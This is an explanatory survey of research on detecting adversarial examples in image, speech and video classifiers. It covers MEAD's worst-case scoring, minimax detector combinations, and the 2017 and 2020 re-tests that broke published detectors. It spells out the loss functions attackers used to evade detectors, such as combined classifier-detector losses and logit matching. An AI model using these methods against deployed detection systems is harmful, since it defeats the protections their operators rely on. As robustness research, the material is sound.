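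FGSM takes a single step, and Carlini and colleagues warn against using it as the only attack in an evaluation. Here it also garbles the transcript instead of planting a chosen phrase, and its effect can be mild. In one of the paper's examples, the model gets 40% of the words wrong in an adversarial clip and 50% wrong in a clean one. LR's prediction error is 1.6 for the adversarial clip and 0.13 for the clean one, so LR responds to the perturbation, not just to bad recognition. The experiment shows that LR can run on a speech model, but not how well it would detect the optimised audio attacks of Carlini and Wagner.

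On video, LR averages 0.94 over two attacks and two models, slightly ahead of VLAD at 0.92.

The traffic-sign experiment comes closest to a physical attack. It uses a ResNet50 classifier and a public dataset of German road signs with 43 classes. LR scores 0.97 on FGSM, 0.99 on PGD, 0.95 on an attack that adds a patch to the sign and 0.94 on one that imitates natural light falling on it. A patch changes a few pixels a great deal, which violates the conjecture's assumption of a small change everywhere. LR still detects the patch attack well, so it may work on attacks that the conjecture doesn't cover.

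An attacker could use patches and light on a real road, but Mumcu and Yilmaz describe no printing, projecting or filming. They worked with image files from the dataset and, for speech, with sound files. Both the patch and the light attack were static. The scores therefore don't measure how LR would perform on a printed patch seen through a camera, where distance, angle and blur would change the early layers' outputs for both clean and attacked signs.

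## Five attack detectors tested on several attacks at once

Layer Regression's 0.98 is an average over attacks, which understates what an attacker who can choose among several attacks can do. Federica Granese and four colleagues had already proposed a stricter way to evaluate attack detectors in *MEAD* (2022). They attacked each test image in several ways and counted a detection only if the detector caught every altered version. On CIFAR-10, the best of the five published detectors they tested had a mean AUROC of 0.718. To reach 95% detection, it had to flag 66% of clean images.

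### How the scoring works

1. Take a clean image and run a group of attacks on it, all with the same norm and budget. The largest groups produce 13 altered versions of the image.
2. Drop the versions that fail to fool the classifier.
3. Run the attack detector on the rest.
4. Count a true positive if it flags every remaining version, and a false negative if it misses even one.

Clean images count in the usual way.

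The usual table of detection rates, one per attack, doesn't show how often a detector catches every attack on the same image, because that depends on whether the misses overlap. Suppose a detector catches 95% of the examples from each of six attacks, and every attack fools the classifier on every image. If the detector misses all six attacks on the same 5% of images, it catches all six on the other 95%. If it misses each attack on a different 5%, it catches all six on only 70% of images. If the misses are independent, the figure is 0.95⁶, or about 74%, and with 13 attacks it would be about 51%.

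The rule also changes what an AUROC means. An image counts as detected only when its least suspicious version exceeds the threshold, so the AUROC compares the lowest of k adversarial scores with one clean score. If an attack detector assigned scores at random, the clean score would be the lowest of the k + 1 with probability 1/(k + 1), so chance is 0.2 for four versions and 0.07 for 13. An attack detector that ignored the perturbation entirely would give every version the same score as the original image, and its AUROC would stay near 0.5. An AUROC of 0.5 is therefore above chance but still a bad result, and values from groups of different sizes are not strictly comparable.

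### Four things an attack can maximise

In most papers on attacks, the attack maximises cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label. MEAD added three other objectives and ran the same attack algorithms with each of the four.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities the classifier gives all the classes before and after the attack. It is the sum over the classes of p · log(p/p′), where p is a class's probability on the clean image and p′ is its probability on the altered one. The Fisher-Rao distance treats the two lists of probabilities as points on a curved surface and measures the distance between them along it, 2 · arccos(Σ√(p · p′)). It can't exceed π, whereas the KL divergence has no upper limit. Neither measure uses the correct label. If the classifier is certain and right about the clean image, though, the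 KL divergence equals the cross-entropy, and both it and the Fisher-Rao distance depend only on the correct label's probability on the altered image. These three objectives should therefore often produce similar attacks.

Unlike the other objectives, Gini impurity measures only how undecided the classifier is about the altered image. MEAD uses the version 1 − √(Σp′²), which is largest when the classifier gives every class the same probability. With two classes, the objectives compare as follows:

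| Probability of the correct class | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 2.30 |
| Gini impurity | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.09 |

The label changes when the probability of the wrong class passes 0.5. Cross-entropy keeps rising beyond that point, so an attack that maximizes it pushes the image deep into the wrong class. Gini impurity peaks at 0.5, so an attack that has crossed the boundary can increase it by moving back towards the boundary. Successful Gini attacks therefore tend to end just past the boundary, where the classifier is unsure. Some other Gini attacks end just short of it and fail, because Gini impurity is symmetric around 0.5.

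Many attack detectors look for signs of a strong attack, such as the unusual internal activity of a classifier that is very confident in a wrong label. When a classifier gives two labels similar confidence, its internal activity is much like its activity on an ordinary ambiguous photograph.

### What the five attack detectors scored

Three of the five attack detectors were supervised. NSS (natural scene statistics) measures regularities in the pixels of ordinary photographs and trains a simple classifier to detect when an attack has disturbed them. KD-BU combines kernel density with dropout uncertainty. LID estimates the local intrinsic dimensionality of the network's internal activity, roughly the number of independent directions in which an input's neighbours spread out. Granese and her colleagues trained all three on clean images and examples from a single PGD setting, so nearly all the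 other attacks in the evaluation were unseen. The other two, feature squeezing and MagNet, don't train on attacks.

In *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection*, Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2023) divide their full set of attacks into 24 groups. Fourteen groups contain PGD run with all four objectives, with one group for each of seven L1 budgets (L1 adds up the changes to all the pixels) and seven L2 budgets. Six groups, one for each L∞ budget from 0.03125 to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, start with the same 12 attacks: PGD, FGSM and BIM, each run with all four objectives. One of these six groups also includes Square Attack, and another also includes an L∞ version of CW. The other four groups each contain one attack: DeepFool, the L2 version of CW, the query-based HopSkipJump, and an attack that rotates the picture by up to 30 degrees and shifts it by up to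 eight pixels.

On CIFAR-10, the five attack detectors had mean AUROCs between 0.530 and 0.718, and false positive rates between 66% and 95% when set to detect 95% of attacks. NSS was the best on both measures. Most of the five did better on MNIST, as expected for the easier dataset.

The means are less strict than the scoring rule suggests, because MEAD takes the worst case only within each group of attacks. It then averages the groups for each norm, and averages the three norms with the rotation attack. Rotation alone therefore makes up a quarter of the result, and NSS does well on it, scoring 0.885. A plain mean over the 24 groups would lower NSS from 0.718 to 0.667, and an attacker free to choose the group would do far better than either figure implies.

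The group with Square Attack shows most clearly how an average can hide a detector's failure on one attack. NSS scores between 0.993 and 0.997 on each of the other 12 attacks in the group, but 0.094 on Square Attack, far below chance. The average of the 13 scores is still 0.927, while NSS's MEAD score for the group is 0.094.

NSS also did better on larger perturbations in L1 and L2. Its AUROC rose from 0.485 to 0.761 as the L1 budget grew from 5 to 40. In L∞, its AUROC rose with the budget up to 0.25, then fell from 0.973 to 0.825 at a budget of 0.5. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that a detector that compares the outputs of two vision models also tends to do better on larger perturbations.

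### The same attack with a different objective

The 2023 paper breaks down the NSS results by objective. In each row of this table, the four middle columns differ only in the objective.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | KL | Fisher-Rao | Gini | All four together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L2 budget 0.5 | 0.683 | 0.680 | 0.684 | 0.690 | 0.633 |
| PGD, L2 budget 1 | 0.844 | 0.843 | 0.847 | 0.793 | 0.764 |
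| PGD, L2 budget 2 | 0.968 | 0.969 | 0.959 | 0.795 | 0.826 |
| FGSM, L∞ budget 0.5 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.849 | 0.848 | not scored separately |

At an L2 budget of 2, replacing cross-entropy with Gini impurity as the attack's loss lowers the AUROC from 0.968 to 0.795 and raises the false positive rate at 95% detection from 14% to 67%. A paper that tested only the cross-entropy loss would have reported the better figures and still correctly described the attack as PGD.

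The values in the Gini column hardly change between budgets of 1 and 2, while those in the other three columns keep rising. This is consistent with an attack that reaches the boundary and gains nothing from a larger budget. The pattern doesn't hold for L∞ steps, which change every pixel. With those, NSS detects large Gini attacks about as well as the others. Unexpectedly, the Fisher-Rao result in the FGSM row is close to the Gini result instead of the cross-entropy result. At that setting, NSS flags 0.6% of clean images when it detects 95% of the cross-entropy examples, but it flags every clean image when it detects 95% of the Fisher-Rao examples. More than 5% of the Fisher-Rao examples must therefore score no higher than the least suspicious clean image.

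Gini attacks can be the easiest of the four to detect. At the smallest L1 budget, the combined attack detector in the same paper scores 0.807 on them and between 0.630 and 0.662 on attacks with the other three objectives.

#### A combined score above its parts

In the third row of the table, NSS scores 0.795 against Gini attacks alone and 0.826 against all four versions together, although detecting all four should be harder than detecting one of them. *MEAD* also notes this oddity.

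The cause is the rule that drops failed attempts. Suppose the Gini attack fools the classifier on 60 of 100 images, and NSS flags 30 of those 60. Its detection rate against Gini attacks is 50%. Suppose another attack fools the classifier on all 100 images, and NSS flags every one. In the combined score, NSS catches both versions of 30 images. It also counts as catching the 40 images on which the Gini attack failed, because only the other attack's version remains. The combined detection rate is therefore 70%. If every rate were computed on the same images, the combined rate could never exceed the lowest single rate. A fairer comparison would use only the images on which every attack succeeds, but that would exclude the images that are hardest to attack.

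### Whether the rule is too harsh

If a detector catches each of six attacks 95% of the time and its misses are independent, MEAD's rule gives it a miss rate of 26%. An attacker who can try all six versions without penalty for the failures would succeed at that rate, while one who has a single try and doesn't know which version will pass would succeed 5% of the time. The dispute is about which attacker a defender should expect.

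An attacker who has a copy of the attack detector can realistically retry without penalty. *Neural Fingerprints for Adversarial Attack Detection* (2024) gives the example of an attack detector that catches 99.9% of attacks. The attacker generates a few thousand adversarial inputs, tests them on the copy, and sends only the few that pass to the live system. The paper proposes drawing an attack detector at random from a large family for each input, so that the attacker can no longer predict the result from tests on a copy.

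However, an attacker with a full copy could also optimise against the attack detector directly. MEAD's attacks target only the classifier, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation. MEAD therefore assumes an unusual attacker, who knows nothing about the attack detector but always chooses the version it misses. The closest real case is probably someone who can run a commercial product privately and see its alarms but not its internals.

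Repeated attempts can expose an attacker if the defender logs queries. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) simulates contests that the defender wins by noticing that someone is building an adversarial example, even if a later attempt would have worked. An attacker could spread the attempts over several accounts, so the defender would have to compare each query with those of all users. In the three cases tested, these comparisons produced no false matches between different users' inputs. *AdvQDet* (2024), which also looks for suspiciously similar queries, caught six adaptive query-based attacks within three queries on average and reduced their success rate to zero. The same attacks got past two earlier systems of this kind between 37% and 100% of the time.

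A log is much less help against PGD, because an attacker with white-box access to the classifier computes the image offline and sends only the finished version. If that image passes, the log contains no earlier attempt. MEAD's rule is too harsh for a service that locks out users after one alarm, but about right for a system that an attacker can test in private. Either way, the per-attack scores are worth publishing next to the combined one, because a reader can't work out either from the other.

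Another drawback of using the rule as a standard is that results from papers with different lists of attacks can't be compared, because adding an attack can lower the score on a fixed set of images but never raise it. AutoAttack avoids this problem for classifiers by using a fixed list of attacks.

### Combining several attack detectors

Granese and colleagues responded to MEAD in 2023 with a method for combining attack detectors that each handle only some attacks. They trained four small networks, one for each objective, to tell clean images from PGD examples. The networks take only the classifier's logits (its raw class scores before conversion to probabilities) as input. Each network performed much worse than NSS on its own. The one trained on Gini attacks detected none of the examples from one PGD attack with the Fisher-Rao objective.

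For each input, each network gives a probability that the input is adversarial. The method looks for a single compromise probability q whose KL divergence from the network that disagrees with it most is as small as possible:

choose q to minimise the largest of D(q₁‖q), D(q₂‖q), D(q₃‖q) and D(q₄‖q).

The solution, q, is a weighted average of the four probabilities, with new weights for every input. The system flags the input if q exceeds a threshold. Because there are only two possible outcomes, the largest divergence always comes from the highest or the lowest of the four probabilities, so q depends only on those two. If three networks give 0.05 and one gives 0.95, q is 0.5, whereas a plain average would be 0.275. A single high probability can therefore raise q a lot, which is sensible when each network detects a different attack. But q is also 0.5 if three networks give 0.95 and one gives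 0.05, so the method ignores how many networks agree.

| CIFAR-10 group | Versions | AUROC of NSS | AUROC of the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L1 budget 5 | 4 | 0.485 | 0.621 |
| PGD, L1 budget 40 | 4 | 0.761 | 0.921 |
| CW, L2 | 1 | 0.564 | 0.534 |
| PGD, FGSM and BIM, L∞ budget 0.03125 | 12 | 0.830 | 0.823 |
| The same with Square Attack, L∞ budget 0.125 | 13 | 0.094 | 0.889 |
| Rotation and shift | 1 | 0.885 | 0.827 |
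| Mean over all 24 groups, weighted as in MEAD | | 0.718 | 0.810 |

On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the same means are about 0.58 for NSS and 0.86 for the combination. On CIFAR-10, however, the combination still flags 53% of clean images when set to detect 95% of attacks, which is too many for practical use. Adding NSS as a fifth detector helped in the groups where NSS had been stronger. At an L∞ budget of 0.03125, it raised the AUROC from 0.823 to 0.899 and cut false positives from 60% to 34%.

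The lead over NSS also depends on the strength of the attacks used for training. The paper repeats the experiment with six L∞ training budgets, and averaging the results in MEAD's way gives these AUROCs on CIFAR-10:

| Training budget | 0.03125 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combination | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| NSS | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

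The main results use 0.125 for the combination, close to its best value. A defender who trained on much stronger attacks would have done better with NSS.

*Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks* (Granese, Romanelli and Piantanida, 2024) presents the same method with a different algorithm for finding the weights. It also proves a bound on the method's error under a new attack, but the bound grows with the statistical distance between the new attack's examples and the familiar ones, so it guarantees little when an attack is very different. The combination scored between 0.571 and 0.786 on a set modelled on AutoAttack, under MEAD's rule.

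Both papers include adaptive attacks, which MEAD had left out. When the attacker targeted the classifier and all four networks together, the AUROC for the 12-attack group at an L∞ budget of 0.25 fell from 0.959 to 0.365. Retraining the networks on adaptive examples raised it only to 0.546, though that was well above the best single network's 0.362. A factor α sets how much weight the attack gives to the networks, and of the values tried (0.1, 1, 5 and 10), the smallest did the most damage in this group. The true figures may therefore be lower, since an attacker could try even smaller values.

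Granese and colleagues reply that such an attacker needs complete access to every attack detector in the pool, and that the defender can always add another. This makes an attack harder, but only while the pool stays secret.

There is better evidence that combining scores can help against an informed attacker. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) uses two scores based on inconsistencies between a network's layers. Under an adaptive attack on CIFAR-10, with 5% false positives, the combined system had a robust accuracy of 33.7%, compared with about 17% for either score alone, so about two thirds of the attacks still succeeded. The combined system did worst when the attack targeted the combined score itself. At 50% false positives, its robust accuracy was 68.5% under that attack and 72% or 73% when the attack targeted one component.

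### Little sign of use since

MEAD's scoring doesn't appear to have become standard practice. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, from October 2026, reports a separate AUROC for each of five attack families. MEAD's rule couldn't apply to the paper's standard test, which uses a separate detector for each attack, but it could apply to the harder test.

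By contrast, AutoAttack, which evaluates classifiers, scores each image by the worst of its attacks. Researchers still build on it, and *Less is more* (2025) studies which of its components matter most. The rule for detectors is similar, but Granese and colleagues point out that detection is harder to score. When testing a classifier, the tester can stop at the first successful attack on an image, but testing a detector requires running every attack because the detector has to catch all the successful ones.

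## Ten early attack detectors re-tested in 2017

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from the first seven papers on detecting adversarial examples. Unlike the attackers in MEAD five years later, theirs knew about the detector, and they attacked each one with a loss written for it. All ten detectors failed, and on CIFAR-10 the altered images still looked the same as the originals.

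Carlini and Wagner judge a method by how much it makes the attacker change the image. They measure this as distortion, the mean L2 length of the change across images that fool the classifier and evade the detector. By their count, five methods added no robustness, three added a little and two helped only on simple datasets. They don't say which methods belong in each group.

The classifiers were small, with 99.4% accuracy on MNIST and 91.5% on CIFAR-10, so the results don't predict how well an attack detector would work on a current model. But the mistakes in the original tests have little to do with model size, and later papers repeat several of them.

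### What the attacker knows

Carlini and Wagner tested the detectors against attackers with three levels of knowledge about them, ranging from none to full. An attacker who doesn't know about the detector runs a static attack on the classifier, which any useful detector should catch. An attacker with full knowledge has white-box access to both the classifier and the detector.

With partial knowledge, the attacker knows the type of attack detector and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. This attacker trains a copy on other data, creates adversarial examples that fool the copy, and sends them to the real system. This can work because adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. The partial-knowledge case needs testing only if the static attack fails and the fully informed one succeeds, because otherwise those two results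 already show whether this attacker would succeed.

### One loss for the classifier and the attack detector

The CW attack steers the image towards the target label with the loss

ℓ(x′) = max(largest other logit − logit of the target class, −κ),

where κ is the confidence. To account for an attack detector, the attacker adds a second loss:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · (ℓ(x′) + ℓ_D(x′)),

where ℓ_D is positive if the attack detector would flag x′ and zero if it would not. A search over values of c sets the balance between a small change and a successful one. This works only if the losses stay roughly the same size throughout. If a loss varies by several orders of magnitude, no single c suits the whole search.

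When the attack detector is itself a network, Carlini and Wagner combine it with the classifier into one network that has an extra class for adversarial inputs. The extra class gets the logit (D(x) + 1) · max Z(x), where D(x) is the detector's score, positive for "adversarial", and max Z(x) is the classifier's largest logit. If the largest logit is 8, a detector score of 0.5 gives the extra class a logit of 12, and the combined network labels the image adversarial. A score of −0.5 gives the extra class a logit of 4, and the classifier's label stands. The ordinary CW attack can then search for an image that the combined network assigns to the target class, because the classifier also assigns such an image to that class and the detector doesn't flag it.

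### A second classifier

Three of the ten methods train a network to recognise attacks. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, retrained the classifier with an extra class for adversarial examples. Gong, Wang and Ku trained a separate network on the images. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached a small network to the classifier's inner layers.

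In the original tests, the extra class did well against weak attacks. On MNIST, it caught nearly every FGSM example and 84% of those from JSMA, an attack that changes a few pixels a lot. But when Grosse and colleagues trained it on FGSM examples and tested it on JSMA examples, it caught fewer than 10%.

Carlini and Wagner retrained the first two methods on CW examples. The retrained detectors caught 98.5% and 98% of static CW attacks on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 they caught 70%, with 40% false positives. The inner-layer network, which its designers proposed only for photographs, caught 99% of FGSM and JSMA examples on CIFAR-10 but 81% of CW examples, with 28% false positives.

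An attacker with full knowledge of the detectors beat all three. Beating the first two took only about 10% more distortion on MNIST and less than 5% more on CIFAR-10. An attacker with partial knowledge did nearly as well. Examples made for one copy of the extra-class network fooled another copy, trained on different images, 98% of the time. These examples had a distortion of 5.3, compared with 5.1 when neither copy had the extra class.

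Metzen and colleagues had already attacked their own detector using a combined loss. With changes of at most 1/255 per pixel, the attack cut the classifier's accuracy below 30% and left the detector's accuracy close to chance. They then trained the detector against this attack, after which it correctly labelled more than 70% of a mixture of clean and adversarial images, compared with 50% for guessing. Carlini and Wagner re-tested only the version without this extra training, so their result doesn't show how well the hardened detector would have done.

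### Principal components

Principal component analysis describes each image as a mixture of fixed patterns, ordered by how much the training images vary along them. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, found that adversarial images have unusual weights on the last patterns, along which clean images hardly vary. Their detector's AUROC on MNIST was 1.00 for both FGSM and an iterative attack. On CIFAR-10, it was 1.00 for FGSM and 0.93 for the iterative attack.

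Hendrycks and Gimpel reported that every FGSM digit from MNIST scored more than ten billion standard deviations from the clean average. Carlini and Wagner reproduced the effect and traced it to the border pixels, which are almost always black because the digits sit in the middle of the image. As a result, the last 74 of the 784 principal components hold less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance. Hendrycks and Gimpel divided each component by its standard deviation, so even the faintest grey in the border became an enormous number. CIFAR-10 photographs have no black border, and on them Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean images and CW examples.

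Hendrycks and Gimpel had also tried to evade their own method, by requiring the score to stay within one standard deviation of the clean average. Their search found no adversarial digits, probably because its steps were too large, since changing one border pixel by 1/255 could push the score outside the permitted range. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded by changing only the earlier components, which kept the score constant.

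Bhagoji and colleagues used the same observation as a defence, training the classifier on only the first principal components. *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (2017) reports that this halved the success of attacks. Carlini and Wagner built 26 versions for MNIST. Fooling the best one, which kept 25 components, took nearly three times as much distortion as fooling the version that kept all 784. But these were fully connected networks, which don't use the spatial layout of the image, and almost any undefended convolutional network was both more accurate and harder to attack. Adding the defence to a convolutional network made no difference.

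In *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, Li and Li (2016) passed principal components and other statistics from the hidden layers through a chain of simple classifiers. They reported an AUROC of 0.907 for one network on ImageNet. They argued that attackers couldn't use gradients against the detector because some of its statistics have none. In the 2017 re-test, a static CW attack defeated it without needing those gradients. The first stage caught 62% of adversarial examples with 37% false positives on MNIST, and 56% with 40% on CIFAR-10.

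Carlini and Wagner also give false positive rates of 92% and 98% for the whole chain, but these are doubtful because the chain they describe differs from Li and Li's. Theirs rejects an image if any stage flags it as adversarial, so false positives accumulate. Li and Li describe a chain that accepts an image as soon as one stage classifies it as clean, so the false positive rate could not exceed the first stage's 37% or 40%. The first-stage results are poor under either rule. Carlini and Wagner did not repeat the test on ImageNet.

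### Statistics of the data distribution

Besides the extra class, Grosse and colleagues proposed a test for whole sets of images. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the largest difference between two sets in the average value of any function from a family of smooth functions. To judge whether the difference is significant, the tester repeatedly pools the two sets, splits them at random and measures again. If the real split gives a larger difference than nearly all the random ones, the sets probably come from different sources.

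On MNIST, Grosse and colleagues' test could reliably detect an attack from 50 FGSM examples or 100 JSMA examples. When Carlini and Wagner tried CW examples, the test did not detect the attack from 100 images on MNIST or from 10,000 on CIFAR-10. This may be because the test responds mostly to large changes, while CW is designed to make small ones. In Grosse and colleagues' own measurements, the discrepancy from the training images was 0.105 for clean images and 0.603 for strong FGSM examples, but only 0.14 for JSMA examples.

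#### Kernel density estimation

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, assume that natural images fill only a small part of the space of possible images, and that an attack pushes an image out of it. Their first method checks whether an image resembles the training images of the class that the classifier gave it. The comparison uses φ(x), the output of the last hidden layer. If X_t is the set of training images with the predicted label t, the density is

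KDE(x) = (1/|X_t|) · Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(s)‖² / σ²), summed over every s in X_t.

The bandwidth σ sets how quickly a training image's contribution to the density shrinks with its distance from x. The method flags x if the density is below a threshold. In an invented example with σ = 1, three training images at distances of 0.5, 1 and 3 from x give a density of 0.38, while three at distances of 2, 2.5 and 3 give 0.007.

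The density test caught static CW attacks on MNIST but failed on CIFAR-10, where 80% of the adversarial images had a higher density than their originals. Feinman and colleagues had found that density fell for 92% of CW examples on CIFAR-10. Their examples came from the L0 version of the attack and changed the images by a mean L2 distance of 2.70, about 16 times the 0.169 that Carlini and Wagner needed on their own undefended classifier. A change that large is much more likely to push an image away from its neighbours.

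To break the method on MNIST, Carlini and Wagner used

ℓ_D(x′) = max(−log KDE(x′) − m, 0),

where m is the median of −log KDE over the training images. The attack keeps working on an image until it looks more typical of its new class than half the training images do. It starts from an ordinary CW example, and 100 randomly chosen training images are enough to estimate the density. An attacker with only 5% of the training data, none of it used by the defender, succeeded at the same distortion.

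### Blurring and randomness

Li and Li also tried replacing each pixel with the average of the 3 × 3 square around it. On detected adversarial images from ImageNet, this raised the share with the right label among the classifier's top five guesses from almost zero to 73%. In the re-test, it undid 80% of static CW examples. But averaging is equivalent to adding a convolutional layer, so an attacker who knows about the blur can treat it and the classifier as a single network. Attacking this combined network required no extra distortion.

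#### Dropout uncertainty

Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen hidden units at each step. Normally all the units are back on when the network is in use. The second method of Feinman and colleagues leaves dropout on, runs the same image through the network T times and measures how much the lists of class probabilities p₁, …, p_T disagree:

U(x) = (1/T) · Σ‖pᵢ‖² − ‖(1/T) · Σpᵢ‖².

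U is the variance of the network's predictions across runs, summed over the classes, so it is zero if every run agrees. If a two-class network alternates between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3), then U = 0.70 − 0.68 = 0.02. Carlini and Wagner used this value as the threshold on MNIST, and the detector flags any input with a higher U.

Uncertainty is meant to catch images near a class boundary, which may still have a normal density, while density is meant to catch images far from the training data that the network still classifies with high confidence. The original results support this. When BIM pushed CIFAR-10 images well past the boundary, uncertainty rose for only 4% of them, but density fell for 99%. Feinman and colleagues therefore combined the two scores and reached an AUROC of 0.926 on MNIST and 0.855 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner attacked each score separately but did not attack the combination.

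Dropout uncertainty detected 75% of adversarial examples from static CW attacks on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. Most of the other methods did much worse on CIFAR-10's photographs.

#### How the obvious loss failed

Carlini and Wagner first attacked dropout uncertainty with a merged network, giving the extra class the logit (1 + U(x) − τ) · max Z(x), where U(x) is the uncertainty and τ is the threshold. The loss correctly describes the attacker's goal, but the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples, so the defence would have seemed fairly robust if they had stopped there.

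U depends on probabilities, which vary far more than logits do. With two classes, doubling the gap between the logits from 10 to 20 makes the probability of the less likely class about 22,000 times smaller. No value of c could therefore balance the terms, and the search stalled.

They then dropped U from the loss. Instead, they drew K fixed copies of the network, each with different units switched off, and added up the ordinary CW losses:

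ℓ′(x′) = ℓ₁(x′) + ℓ₂(x′) + … + ℓ_K(x′).

If all the copies give an image the target label, any other random copy probably will too, so the image's uncertainty is low. This attack succeeded 98% of the time against the same defence.

### Which method held up best

The table gives the distortion that a fully informed attacker needed, where Carlini and Wagner report a figure for it.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
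|---|---|---|
| No defence | 2.05 | 0.169 |
| Extra class | 2.26 | under 5% more |
| Separate network | 2.31 | under 5% more |
| Inner-layer network | not reported | 0.227 |
| Kernel density | 3.81 | static attack suffices |
| Dropout uncertainty | 3.68 | 1.1 |

Dropout uncertainty held up best overall, and it is the only method that Carlini and Wagner don't consider completely broken. On MNIST, evading kernel density required slightly more distortion than evading dropout, although they call dropout's distortion of 3.68 the largest. At these levels, people begin to notice the changes to the digits. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner describe dropout's distortion of 1.1 as a fivefold increase, but the changes remain invisible.

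Later papers sometimes cite the ranking without mentioning the failures. *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2022) describes detection based on kernel density and uncertainty as the most robust of the ten approaches. That may be a fair comparison, but one of the two scores failed on CIFAR-10 even against an attacker who wasn't trying to evade it, and an informed attacker evaded the other 98% of the time.

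The table also helps explain why success on MNIST doesn't carry over to CIFAR-10. If spread evenly, a distortion of 2.05 changes each MNIST pixel by about 7% of its range, while one of 0.169 changes each CIFAR-10 value by about 0.3%, so detectors have a much smaller change to find in the photographs. Carlini and Wagner add that kernel density works much like a search for the nearest training images, an approach already known to defend MNIST well.

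### The recommendations and what became of them

Carlini and Wagner made five recommendations for testing a new defence:

1. Use a strong iterative attack, not only FGSM or JSMA.
2. Show that an attacker who knows the defence also fails, using a loss that covers both the classifier and the attack detector.
3. Report the detection rate together with the false positive rate, at least at 1% false positives.
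4. Test on more than MNIST.
5. Release the code. They had to rebuild seven of the ten methods because the designers had not released theirs.

The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues turned much of this advice into a checklist, which includes testing with adaptive attacks, releasing code and trained models, and plotting how the rejection threshold affects clean inputs. Strong attacks and harder datasets are now common, as in the tests of Layer Regression. Adaptive tests are more common than in 2017 but far from universal, and many that designers run on their own defences later prove too weak. The advice to report detection rates at a 1% false positive rate has had less effect, and neither MEAD nor the main results for Layer Regression follow it.

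Some researchers cited the 2017 study as a reason to test only against attackers who don't know about the defence. Carlini and Wagner had included such attackers to show that some methods failed even against them. In the 2019 guide, they regret not making this explicit and ask others to stop citing the study that way.

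## Attack detectors that passed their authors' adaptive tests and later failed

By 2020, many researchers were attacking their own defences before publishing them, as the 2017 study had advised. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences and got past every one. Most of the original papers included an adaptive attack, but at least two, neither about detection, did not. Tramèr and colleagues chose each defence to illustrate an idea, so the thirteen are not a random sample, but the paper reports on every defence they chose.

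Four of the thirteen detect adversarial images, and a fifth, the temporal-dependency test, detects doctored speech. The attacks on them used only well-known tools. In the first two cases below, the designers had also used sensible attack methods, but with an objective that didn't match the attacker's goal.

### Comparing predictions with and without noise

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds Are Odd*, assume that random noise changes a classifier's output more for adversarial images than for clean ones. Their detector measures how far the predicted class's lead over another class shrinks when it adds noise η to the image. If z is the list of logits, y the predicted class and i another class, the score is

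[z_y(x) − z_i(x)] − average over η of [z_y(x + η) − z_i(x + η)].

The detector flags the image if the score for any class i exceeds a threshold. In this invented example, both of the usual attacks score high, but for different reasons.

| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photograph | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| PGD example | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| CW example | 0.5 | −5 | 5.5 |

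PGD gives the wrong class an abnormally large lead, while CW stops just past the boundary, where noise easily reverses the prediction.

Roth and colleagues also tried an attack that accounted for the noise by combining PGD with expectation over transformation, which averages the gradient over many random draws of the noise. This makes the wrong label persist under the noise, but the attack still maximises the classifier's loss, so that label's lead stays abnormally large. They reported a detection rate of 71.4% against this attack on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255.

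Tramèr and colleagues replaced the objective. They picked a clean image x_t from another class and searched for an altered image with the same logits:

minimise ‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖².

An image with the logits of an ordinary photograph also has an ordinary lead. This attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector flagged only 17% of the attacked images. A version of the detector with ten sources of noise, which takes more computation, flagged 10%. It did worse because each source needs a looser threshold to keep the overall false positive rate fixed.

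When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged over the noise, the detection rate fell to 0%, lower than the detector's false positive rate on real photographs. The attack would probably fail against a classifier that had been trained on attacked images (adversarial training), because the logits of such classifiers are hard to manipulate. Roth and colleagues' detector might therefore work better with an adversarially trained classifier.

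### A detector for each class

Yin and colleagues (2020) trained a separate detector for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They trained the cat detector, for example, to give high scores to photographs of cats and low scores to photographs of other classes that had been slightly changed to raise its score. An ordinary classifier then assigns each new image to a class, and the system rejects the image if that class's detector gives it a low score.

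Tramèr and colleagues expected this defence to hold up because its design was simple and Yin and colleagues seemed to have tested it well. Yin and colleagues' adaptive attack first changed the classifier's label, then raised the highest score among the detectors for all the wrong classes. But only the detector for the predicted class can reject the image. If the classifier now calls a cat a dog while the truck detector has the highest score, the attack uses its allowed changes to the image to raise the truck detector's score, and the dog detector still rejects the image.

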